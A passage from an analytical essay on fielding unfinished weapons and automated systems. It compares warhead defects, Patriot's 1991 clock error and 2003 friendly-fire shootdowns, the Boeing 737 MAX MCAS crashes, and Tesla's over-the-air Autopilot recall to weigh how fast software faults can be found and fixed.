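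The study's definition of delay is a more serious problem for early fielding. It measures delay in reaching initial operational capability, the point at which a unit has the weapon and is trained to use it, so a missile that arrives on time with a dud warhead does not count as late. This may help explain Polaris's reputation as a success despite the W47.

The surviving record is also biased. Atlas, Titan, Minuteman and Polaris all reached the field, but the Pentagon canceled Skybolt, a concurrent program for a bomber-carried missile, over its cost. Among weapons that did enter service, some defects must have gone unnoticed until retirement. By 1958 the United States had retired 11 warhead designs at an average age of under four and a half years, which left little time for problems to develop or for anyone to recognize them.

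Secrecy hides other defects. Many of the facts in Miller and colleagues' account had never appeared in an unclassified publication before 1987, and even then they had to leave one of the warheads they discussed unnamed. These gaps make the record look better than it was. But they chose their cases to show Congress why nuclear testing should continue, which may make warheads in general look worse. Their figure of one third is a reasonable sign that defects after deployment were common, but it is a poor basis for predicting how often other weapons will fail.

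### Retrofits compared with updates

Missiles and software systems differ most in how much work it takes to repair them. Every defective W47 needed a new primary, but a software flaw found late can be fixed without a long, expensive retrofit program. That removes much of the financial case against concurrency.

Software also avoids the W68's problem of reproducing parts exactly. No two batches of explosive are exactly alike, and the people who remember how to make a part eventually retire. A software team can test the exact version that every unit will run, and it can often restore the previous version if an update goes wrong. The Navy could not go back to the old W68 because the old explosive would have decomposed again.

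Defects in military AI may be just as hard to find as defects in warheads, however. The W80, a cruise missile warhead, passed its non-nuclear tests, including tests at low temperature. But when scientists exploded one in the cold, just as the design was ready for deployment, it produced only a small fraction of its expected yield. Developers who test a targeting model in simulation face the same difficulty, because the simulation may leave out whatever makes the model fail. Unlike warhead designers, though, they can run realistic exercises without exploding anything, as often as time and money allow.

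Faster delivery of a fix would have helped the Army with the W52 only after a test had exposed the fault. Scientists then proved a new design in less than three months, and an instant update would have spared the Army the wait for rebuilt warheads. It would not have shortened the period before the test, when the weak warheads were already in the stockpile and nobody knew about the fault.

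## The Patriot missile in 1991 and 2003

Unlike the nuclear missiles, the Patriot air defense system has been used in wars, and the Army changed its software before, during and after them. In 1991 a software correction reached one battery in Saudi Arabia the day after an Iraqi Scud missile had killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot crews killed three allied airmen whose aircraft the system had misidentified as missiles. Patriot followed rules that programmers had written, so its faults should have been easier to find and fix than those of a learned model.

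### A small error in the clock

The Army first deployed Patriot in 1982 to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, and expected each battery to run for only a few hours before moving. In the late 1980s, engineers adapted it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles by changing its software and giving the interceptor a new fuse and heavier fragments. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reports that the United States had only a handful of the new interceptors when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Factories then worked around the clock, and in 1991 Patriot crews became the first to use a ballistic missile defense in combat.

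After the war, Congress asked its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), why the battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had failed. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the computer predicted a missile's path. When the radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. It then searches only a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer identifies it as a Scud and the battery can fire. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer does not find the Scud and the battery does not fire.

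Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is a fraction that never ends, like one third in decimals, and the computer had only 24 bits to store it. The stored value was too small by about one part in a million (2⁻²⁰), so the error grew with every tick:

error per tick = 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

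error after 100 hours = 3,600,000 ticks × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud covers more than half a kilometer in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift as the battery kept running:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

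Army officials told GAO that Patriot would fail to track a Scud once the radar's tracking window had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours of continuous operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

Two of the published figures need correcting, though neither correction changes the conclusion. The table implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 meters per second, but GAO's text gives 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 meters per second, which would make the final shift 575 meters. The table is probably closer, since Sullivan and colleagues put a Scud's speed at about 2,000 meters per second at the height where Patriot tried to hit it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992), an online text copy, misprints the eight-hour error as 0.0025 seconds instead of 0.0275.

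### An update that may have caused the fault

The cut-off fraction doesn't fully explain the failure. Robert Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pointed out in 1992 that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the computer started. If the computer converts the times of both pulses with the same slightly wrong fraction, nearly all of the error cancels when it subtracts one from the other. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would shift a Scud's predicted position by about two millimeters.

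Skeel writes in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the error stopped canceling because of an earlier update. When the Army sent Patriot to the Gulf, programmers changed the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one change added a more accurate way of converting the clock time. The program needed this conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not add it to all of them. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the difference between them grew for as long as the computer ran.

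If Skeel is right, the fault was a regression, and after 100 hours the older software would have tracked the Scud better than the improved version did. A short test would probably have missed it, because after an hour the gate had moved only seven meters. Skeel mentions "further inquiries" without saying who answered them. GAO's auditors examined the program's machine instructions and don't mention an incomplete update, but they also don't explain why the errors did not cancel, as Skeel does. His version is likely, though one short article is not enough to establish it.

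### Fifteen days in February

In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army did roughly what proponents of early fielding now recommend. It fielded a partly proven system, learned from each Scud attack and modified the software six times during the conflict. Crews had to shut a Patriot down for at least one to two hours to install each version.

But the Army had trouble finding out how well the system was working. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders decided not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, though Israeli commanders did attach them. On February 11, 1991, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials there thought the Israelis were unusual in running a battery for so long, but they wrote a correction and released it on February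 16.

On February 21, 1991, the Patriot Project Office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and said a software change was on its way. It did not say how long was too long. The Dhahran battery must have been running since that day or earlier. The Scud hit the barracks on February 25, and the new software reached Dhahran on February 26. Army officials said the delay came from having to arrange air and ground transport during a war.

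Programmers took five days to write the fix, and the Army took ten to deliver it to Dhahran. A wireless link could have delivered the fix nine days before the attack, if the link worked and the crew could spare an hour or two to install it. This case strongly supports faster delivery.

The crew could also have prevented the failure without new software. Switching the computer off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Doing so every eight hours would have interrupted coverage for at most four and a half minutes a day and kept the gate's shift to about 20 percent. The officials in Alabama could have worked out the safe limit from the Israeli data, since a gate that shifts by 20 percent in eight hours will shift by 50 percent in 20 hours. GAO found that they never made this calculation, because they presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for it to matter.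 They had already sent a message, and one with an instruction to restart every eight hours would have been enough.

After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems. Such a test before the war might have exposed the fault, but the developers expected a battery to move every few hours and had little reason to run one for four days. More time for development would therefore not necessarily have helped.

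Fetter, Lewis and Gronlund (1993) count 31 deaths from more than 80 Iraqi Scuds, and 28 of those deaths came from this one failure at Dhahran. The same missile wounded 98 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. An army that judged the danger by the casualties of the first five weeks would have expected very little harm from waiting another day.

### Whether a working Patriot would have hit the Scud

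The fix would have let the battery track the missile and fire at it, but the interceptors might still have missed. Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, studied news videos of Patriot launches and found about 25 clear misses over Saudi Arabia, most of them by hundreds of meters. Patriot's warhead sprays pellets that are unlikely to hit anything more than 5 to 10 meters away. In *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, Postol (1992) told Congress that the true success rate could be well below 10 percent, "possibly even zero".

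The Army and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, had put the rate in Saudi Arabia at 80 percent or better. Postol calculated that if this were true, the odds against seeing 25 misses and one hit in a random sample would be more than 60,000 to 1. News videos are not a random sample, but the bias would have to be extreme to explain a gap that large. The Army's own figure for the whole war fell from 96 percent in March 1991 to 69 percent that May and 59 percent in April 1992. Sullivan and colleagues found most of the technical objections to the video analysis unconvincing.

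This affects how much harm the late delivery did. If a working battery had a 59 percent chance of saving everyone in the barracks, a timely fix would have saved about 17 lives on average. At 10 percent, it would have saved about three. Postol did not discuss the Dhahran attack in his testimony, and nobody can know what would have happened to that missile.

The dispute also shows how little the Army could learn from using the weapon. A symbol on the operator's screen suggested success whenever an interceptor's signal stopped at the expected moment, even if the interceptor had exploded far from the Scud. Patriot's chief engineer told GAO that the system would record a kill even if an interceptor detonated at up to six times the required distance. In Saudi Arabia, the Army treated a lack of ground damage as evidence of success, although its searches were incomplete. Six software changes in one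 war is fast even by today's standards, but the people making them could not reliably tell whether Patriot was hitting Scuds.

### Two allied aircraft in 2003

Between the two wars, the Pentagon spent about $3 billion improving Patriot. During the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, the system performed much better against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. They destroyed eight and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

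But Patriot crews also shot down two friendly aircraft. Late on March 22, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria were based on the many such missiles available worldwide and were so broad that the descending Tornado met them. The investigators thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have. Narrowing them would have meant changing some settings, one of the easiest kinds of software correction, but if the criteria were too narrow, the computer could have missed a real attack.

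Other safeguards failed that night. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a system in which friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado's transponder did not answer, probably because it had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew knew little about the other aircraft in the area.

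According to the British account, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study of how people and machines worked together in the system, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the computer. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

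On April 2 a Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol suggests that nearby Patriot radars confused each other. A pulse from one radar could bounce off an aircraft and reach a second radar slightly later than that radar's own pulse, creating a false target farther away. A delay of a tenth of a millisecond would place the false target about 15 kilometers behind the aircraft, where it could seem to fall like a missile. This explanation is a guess, and the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to identify the exact causes.

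In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery, apparently mistaking it for an enemy one, but nobody was hurt. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, so two of their 11 targets, or 18 percent, were friendly. The share was so high partly because there were so few enemy targets. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles Iraq fired at defended areas. The two shootdowns amount to one in every 20,500 sorties. By the rule of three, testers would need more than 60,000 sorties without a shootdown to show that the rate was lower than that.

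### What the Army knew beforehand

The underlying faults were much more common than shootdowns, so testers had found them without needing 60,000 sorties. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified what it tracked. Later software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the crews' training did not include the information. The Defense Science Board wrote that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises, and that the board "remains puzzled" why nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

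Some of these warnings were about ten years old. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, tests in the early 1990s had already revealed communications problems in telling friend from foe. Coyle had also described such problems in an official report in 1995. The Army could have changed Patriot's software at any time in those years, and did change it, but had other priorities. Delivering updates faster would not have helped, because nobody had written a sufficient fix.

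Crews saw further warnings just before the war. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battalion, watched false missiles appear on its screens in Kuwait. Once, a Raytheon employee burst into the operations center shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said they had nearly fired on a Navy F/A-18. An officer reported the false tracks to higher command daily. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) also quotes an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The battalion's data recorders were not working when White died. Recorders had also gone unused in the Gulf War, 12 years earlier.

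Riggs relies partly on unnamed sources for what happened after he left the unit. If they are right, some crews became more cautious before the software was changed. Another battery's screen relabeled White's companion aircraft as a missile, and the crew had orders to fire but waited to check the flight data. The next day, the crew that had mistakenly fired on White saw 15 missiles on its screen at once and fired at none of them, because it no longer trusted the system. Holding fire probably saved some pilots, but a crew that ignores its screen may also ignore a real missile.

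### The repairs after 2003

The Army responded with new software, equipment and procedures. Its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command posts and software that was better at identifying and classifying objects. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over firing. The Royal Air Force decided to check every aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system after takeoff and to make sure the Tornado's cockpit warning covered every kind of failure.

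A larger software package, Post-Deployment Build 6, was supposed to correct many of the problems from the war. Its test crews trained until the summer of 2006, more than three years after the shootings. Hawley reports that in the test that followed, engagements of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Poor training may explain some of this, since the crews had completed their courses without reaching the required standard. But other Army units would have to use the same software with similar training. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more skill than its training provided.

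Hawley's team then came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, with a promise that someone would fix the problems later. Army rules required program managers to submit a recovery plan for faults in equipment, but required no such plan for faults in training. A force that relies on correcting weapons after fielding them therefore needs a way to correct crew training as well as software.

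The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that the user test of Build 7, a later version of the software, began in May 2012 and ended the following January with a second test for regressions. Eight months is a long time to leave a known danger in service, but the experience with Build 6 suggests that skipping the test would have been a mistake.

### Ding's comparison of four cases

Political scientists have usually explained military accidents in one of two ways. Normal accidents theory holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave operators little time to intervene. High reliability theory holds that an organization can prevent accidents if its members are experienced, learn from mistakes and can depart from procedure when necessary. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that both theories mainly concern what happens after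 the military receives a system, and that many accidents begin years earlier, when contractors design the software with little input from its users.

Ding blames the "waterfall" method, in which developers fix the requirements, then design, build and test the software in that order. Users see the software near the end, when major changes are expensive. As a result, the controls can be confusing, developers may not know how people will use the system, and known hazards can remain because it is too late to redesign the system. At Dhahran, for instance, the developers did not expect crews to run a Patriot battery for days.

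In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. In the 1970s one of the system's engineers, a combat veteran, had argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but lost the argument. The Navy spent only one meeting of a few hours reviewing the design. In 2017 the crew of the destroyer John S. McCain lost track of which station controlled the ship's propellers, and the ship hit an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. The developers had not consulted the Navy's usability experts, and crews later said they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to the touch screens.

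Ding's other accident case is the Patriot in 2003. He grants that normal accidents theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown, because interference between radars was hard to foresee, and that the crews lacked the experience high reliability theory calls for. But he argues that problems with identification friend or foe (IFF) were well known, and that even experienced crews would have had little time or information to overrule the computer.

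The evacuation of Kabul in August 2021 is a contrasting case. Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software unit, had developed the flight-scheduling program through repeated trials with its users. The program began to fail when the number of flights grew beyond what it could handle. Within 12 hours the developers made several fixes, testing them first on a separate copy while liaison officers passed on what the users needed. The military directed 2,627 flights and moved more than 120,000 people. This is good evidence that a capable team can repair software safely in the middle of an operation. However, Ding notes that the worst likely result of a mistake was that a plane would miss aerial refueling and have to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. He doubts that continuous delivery suits nuclear command and control.

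His argument gives some support to early fielding, since users who get a weapon sooner can comment on it sooner. But users can also comment on a prototype at a test range, where their mistakes won't kill anyone. The Patriot crews of 2003 and the testers had reported the problems, and the people who could have fixed them did not do enough. Early fielding would have produced more reports of the same kind.

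### How much four cases can prove

Detailed cases are useful for showing how something happened. Ding uses records from before the accidents where he can, which reduces the risk of hindsight bias. For the Vincennes, he draws on a GAO review of Aegis testing whose interviews ended more than three months before the shooting. He also chose accidents that scholars often explain with the rival theories, which makes them a harder test of his own theory.

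The cases are much weaker evidence of how often a development method leads to accidents. All three accidents involved waterfall software and the one success did not, but most military software of the period may have come from waterfall projects. If 90 percent of it did, and the method made no difference to safety, three accidents picked at random would all involve waterfall software 73 percent of the time. Ding includes no waterfall system that worked safely for decades and no frequently updated one that killed people. Kabul also differs from the other cases in more than its development method, since a scheduling program doesn't fire missiles or steer a ship.

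Dhahran may be the missing example of a frequently updated system that failed. The Army was changing Patriot's software every few weeks in response to what its users saw, and if Skeel is right, one of those changes created the fault. Frequent updating could still be a good policy, because other changes may have saved lives. GAO counted six wartime modifications but investigated only the fault behind the 28 deaths, so nobody can tell from its work how many updates helped and how many did harm.

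## The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes and after

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. By the time of the second crash, Boeing had spent about four months on a software fix that one of its officials had expected to take about six weeks, and the fix was still not finished. At Dhahran, by contrast, the corrected software existed, but the Army was too slow to deliver it. Boeing had a regulator to check its work, detailed flight data and no enemy, which are better conditions for fixing a fault than any army has in wartime.

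### One sensor and a repeating command

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they change how it handles when its nose is high. To keep the aircraft within federal rules, Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS monitors the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing can lose lift, so MCAS tilts the small horizontal wing at the tail to push the nose down.

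The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor stuck at a high value, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight for up to ten seconds. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go because the sensor reading was still high. To end the cycle, they had to cut power to the tail's motor. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the first flight that crashed, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

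MCAS originally worked only at high speeds. In 2016 Boeing extended it to a wide range of speeds and let it move the tail more than four times as far, according to Insurance Journal (2020), which summarized a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction within four seconds, so it gave MCAS a less critical safety rating that did not require a more complex assessment. But in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing also judged that repeated activations would be no worse than a single one. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Indonesian investigators later concluded that the assumptions about pilots were wrong.

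A second software fault affected a cockpit alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a programming mistake, it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, so more than 80 percent of the fleet lacked it. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and could have corrected the code at any time, but chose to put off the correction until 2020, when a new model of the MAX was due. The company told neither the airlines nor the regulator until after the first crash. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it could have pointed the crews to the bad sensor.

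### From October 2018 to March 2019

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft had suffered similar problems on its previous flight, after mechanics installed a faulty sensor. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), a summary of the official Indonesian investigation, says that flight's crew reported the defect incompletely and nobody repaired it before Flight 610.

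Investigators quickly suspected the sensor. On November 6 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the repeated nose-down movements and told pilots to follow an existing checklist for a runaway tail motor. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made similar instructions mandatory. Neither document mentioned MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft but deleted the reference, and later explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had gotten the FAA's permission to leave it out of their manuals. Boeing described the system to airlines on November 10, after many had asked for more information.

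Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the Air Force who specializes in how people use machines, told Congress that the instructions were clearly insufficient. They listed many possible symptoms without explaining how MCAS produced them, and an MCAS malfunction did not look like the runaway motor that pilots had learned to recognize. The FAA also required no new training.

The FAA told the U.S. House of Representatives that it had already settled on a design change to the software when it issued its instructions, nine days after the crash. On November 27 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish", or until early January. Boeing later worked toward April 12, 2019, and the FAA expected a fix by July.

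Nobody has shown exactly why the January date slipped, but approval and training account for some of the delay. The FAA's certification engineers had never examined MCAS in detail, and began their own review only in January. At the end of that month, Boeing proposed that pilots need only read some material about the revised system. On March 1 the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal, but warned that the change might require more training. It planned to run simulator tests on March 13.

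On March 10, three days before those tests, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS again. Wireless delivery, which car makers now use for recalls, would not have saved the people aboard, because Boeing had no approved software to send. An earlier fix might have saved them, and Boeing was already considering one that limited MCAS to a single activation. If Boeing had installed it in January, the aircraft would probably have been much easier for the pilots to control. A quick, imperfect update can therefore be better than a thorough one that arrives too late, provided it weakens the dangerous function and adds nothing worse.

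### The FAA's estimate of future crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA applied its standard risk formula, which works much like the exposure-window calculation. Its analysts assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and that this would kill everyone aboard and some people on the ground. In December 2018 they estimated that, without a fix, a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents and more than 2,900 deaths. The House committee spreads these accidents over 30 years, or about one every two years. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the period as 45 years, and quotes the committee's chairman as saying that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer.

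That sounds like a reason to stop flying, but the same estimate implied a low risk over a few months. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, 15.4 accidents among 4,800 aircraft is about one for every 9,400 years that an aircraft spends in service. The fleet grew from about 240 to 387 between the crashes, so it accumulated roughly 113 such years:

expected crashes = 113 ÷ 9,400 ≈ 0.012, or a chance of about one in 80

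The answer depends heavily on how often crews are assumed to fail. Two crews had met the fault on consecutive flights of the Lion Air aircraft, and one had crashed. If half of all crews failed instead of one in 100, the chance of another crash before March 10 would have been about 45 percent. Two flights are too few to establish a failure rate, but they should have made the FAA doubt that only one crew in 100 would fail. The inspector general later found that the agency lacked measured data on how pilots react to unusual situations, according to HSToday.

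The FAA says the estimate was only one of the things it considered, and that it had already acted by issuing instructions and requiring a redesign. But the estimate helped set the deadline for that redesign. Agency staff presented it to a review board three times between November and February, with a Boeing safety engineer observing. On February 13, an FAA manager and Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX signed a schedule based on it. The Columbian wrote that the assessment led to the decision to let the MAX keep flying, and that the FAA declined to discuss it with the National Academies panel that reviewed the method.

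The agency's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, told the House committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. In mid-February, he and his colleagues were still describing the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Between the crashes, Boeing delivered almost 150 more aircraft with the faulty software, so the number of people at risk kept growing while engineers worked on the fix.

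### Twenty months on the ground

Within two days of the Ethiopian crash, China, Britain, France and several other countries had grounded the MAX, but the FAA said it had no basis to do so. Citing an inspector general's report, Wallace wrote in CNN's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation* that engineers at the office overseeing Boeing had recommended grounding because the two crashes looked alike. One engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the agency's standard, but nobody completed or reviewed it. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* presents the same report as describing a delay to get better data rather than an override of the engineers. On March 13, new satellite data and a part from the wreckage linked the crashes, and the FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

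The grounding ended the danger from MCAS immediately, but the software was far from ready. The FAA did not approve the aircraft's return until November 18, 2020, more than 20 months after the grounding and almost 25 months after the Lion Air crash. The work grew because reviewers found that Boeing could not correct MCAS in isolation. The FAA told the House that, while testing Boeing's proposal in 2019, it decided to examine how MCAS worked within the larger system that adjusts the tail, and that this led to more extensive changes.

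The corrected software had problems too. In January 2020 engineers installed a new version on a test aircraft, and its two flight control computers failed to start properly. The fault was in software that monitored the start-up, and it had not appeared in simulators. In April Boeing announced another update for two more problems, which engineers had found while no passengers were aboard. One could make the tail motor run away for reasons unrelated to MCAS, and the other could disconnect the autopilot during the final approach to a runway. It is unclear whether software changes introduced those two faults or the aircraft had always had them.

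Other problems did not cause the crashes but needed physical repairs, which a wireless update could not have made. Electrical wires ran too close together in about 12 places, where a short circuit could in rare cases have left the pilots unable to control the tail. Boeing asked to leave the wires as they were, but the FAA refused. Inspectors also found rags, tools and other debris in about half of the roughly 400 undelivered aircraft they checked. Workers had also damaged the electrical shielding on some engine covers.

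The final changes went well beyond MCAS itself. Boeing told AIN (2020) that a single sensor could no longer activate MCAS and that the new version would not activate repeatedly. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) also describes a new software design that uses both flight control computers at the same time. The FAA checked the design changes itself, whereas before the crashes it had delegated checks of MCAS to Boeing employees. Even so, investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, after the original assumption about their reaction time had already proved wrong.

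From the aircraft's return to service through 2024, no MAX crash was linked to MCAS. How strongly this shows that the fix worked depends on how dangerous the original version was. Suppose an average of 1,000 aircraft flew for four years, a total of 4,000 years of service. At the FAA's estimated crash rate, even an uncorrected fleet would have had about a 65 percent chance of no crash. But the original fleet had two crashes in roughly 280 years of service, and at that rate an uncorrected fleet would have had about 28 crashes in 4,000 years. The fix therefore very probably worked, but it could not make the rest of the aircraft safe. In January 2024 a manufacturing fault caused a panel to blow out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA grounded part of the fleet again.

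MCAS was a fairly simple program written by hand, so engineers could read its rules, see why a bad sensor set it off, and limit what it could do. They still needed two years, partly because they had to check how the change affected everything around it. With a learned model, they would have the same checking to do but could not read the rules. Two years is not a good forecast for other systems, though, because an airliner has to meet much higher safety standards than most weapons, and the FAA could take its time without risking another crash once the fleet was grounded.

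### When a force at war could ground its weapons

The National Academies observe that an aircraft is absolutely safe only when it is out of service. Grounding the MAX cost Boeing and the airlines a lot of money, but few people depended on the plane for their safety. The 387 aircraft belonged to 59 airlines, most of which could put at least some passengers on other planes. When a military grounds a weapon, however, the people the weapon was protecting may be killed.

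Whether to ground a weapon depends largely on whether something else can do its job. In the earlier example of a weapon that kills the wrong person once in 2,000 uses, grounding it was worthwhile only if fewer than one use in 2,000 would have saved a life. Suppose artillery can do 90 percent of the same work without making such errors. Grounding the weapon then gives up only a tenth of its benefit, so it is worthwhile if fewer than one use in 200 would have saved a life. A force that fields an unfinished weapon therefore has good reason to keep the old one in service, with trained crews and ammunition, until the new one is proven.

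A commander might instead keep the weapon in use and warn its operators, much as Boeing and the FAA kept the 737 MAX flying and warned its pilots in November 2018. A warning works only if the operators can recognize the failure and have time to act. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had minutes, and Patriot crews in 2003 had a minute at most. Restricting where the weapon may fire is usually safer than relying on a warning.

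Commanders also need to decide in advance how much evidence is enough to ground a weapon. The FAA had satellite tracks, wreckage and the data from the first crash, and still took three days to ground the 737 MAX. After a suspicious strike in war, the wreckage may be behind enemy lines and the operators may be under pressure to keep firing. The inspector general recommended that the FAA write down how it makes such decisions, and an army could do the same before it fields a weapon. It should probably keep the threshold secret, because an enemy who knew that two suspicious incidents would ground every copy of a weapon could try to stage them.

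## Over-the-air recalls of automated cars

Boeing had no approved software fix to send when the second 737 MAX crashed. Makers of automated cars, by contrast, often finish a correction within weeks and send it over the air (by wireless link), without calling the car into a workshop. More than two million American cars have received safety corrections this way. These corrections are probably the largest body of evidence on repairing automation already in use.

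The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, treats a fix for a safety defect as a recall, even when no car goes back to a dealer. If the agency later doubts that the fix worked, it can investigate by opening a recall query. It has opened one into Tesla and one into the robotaxi company Waymo. In both cases, finding out whether the fix worked has taken much longer than sending it to most of the cars.

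### Tesla's five-part remedy

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall of about 2.03 million cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. A letter to the company, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), describes the five changes that Tesla made:

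| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers lose track of which functions are on | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull and, if the driver overrides the steering by accident, switches off cruise control as well |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
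| Drivers stop supervising the car | A one-week suspension of Autopilot after three or five forced shutoffs |
| Drivers may miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

NHTSA opened its recall query four and a half months later and sent Tesla its first findings on May 6, 2024. It knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy, though its summary lists no injuries. In nine, the car hit something in its path, and in six it lost traction on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally overridden the automatic steering, which turned it off but left cruise control running.

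The single-pull setting was meant to prevent that confusion, but Tesla left it off by default on cars that were already on the road, so the setting had no effect in those cars unless owners found it in a menu and turned it on. NHTSA's testers also found that a driver could change it while driving. The agency did not say whether any of the five drivers had switched it on.

NHTSA also tested the remedy at its own research center. When the driver-facing camera was obscured, testers found no difference between repaired and unrepaired cars in when the warnings began. This result is preliminary and covers only that condition, so the remedy may have helped when the camera had a clear view, but a driver who wants to look away has a reason to cover the camera.

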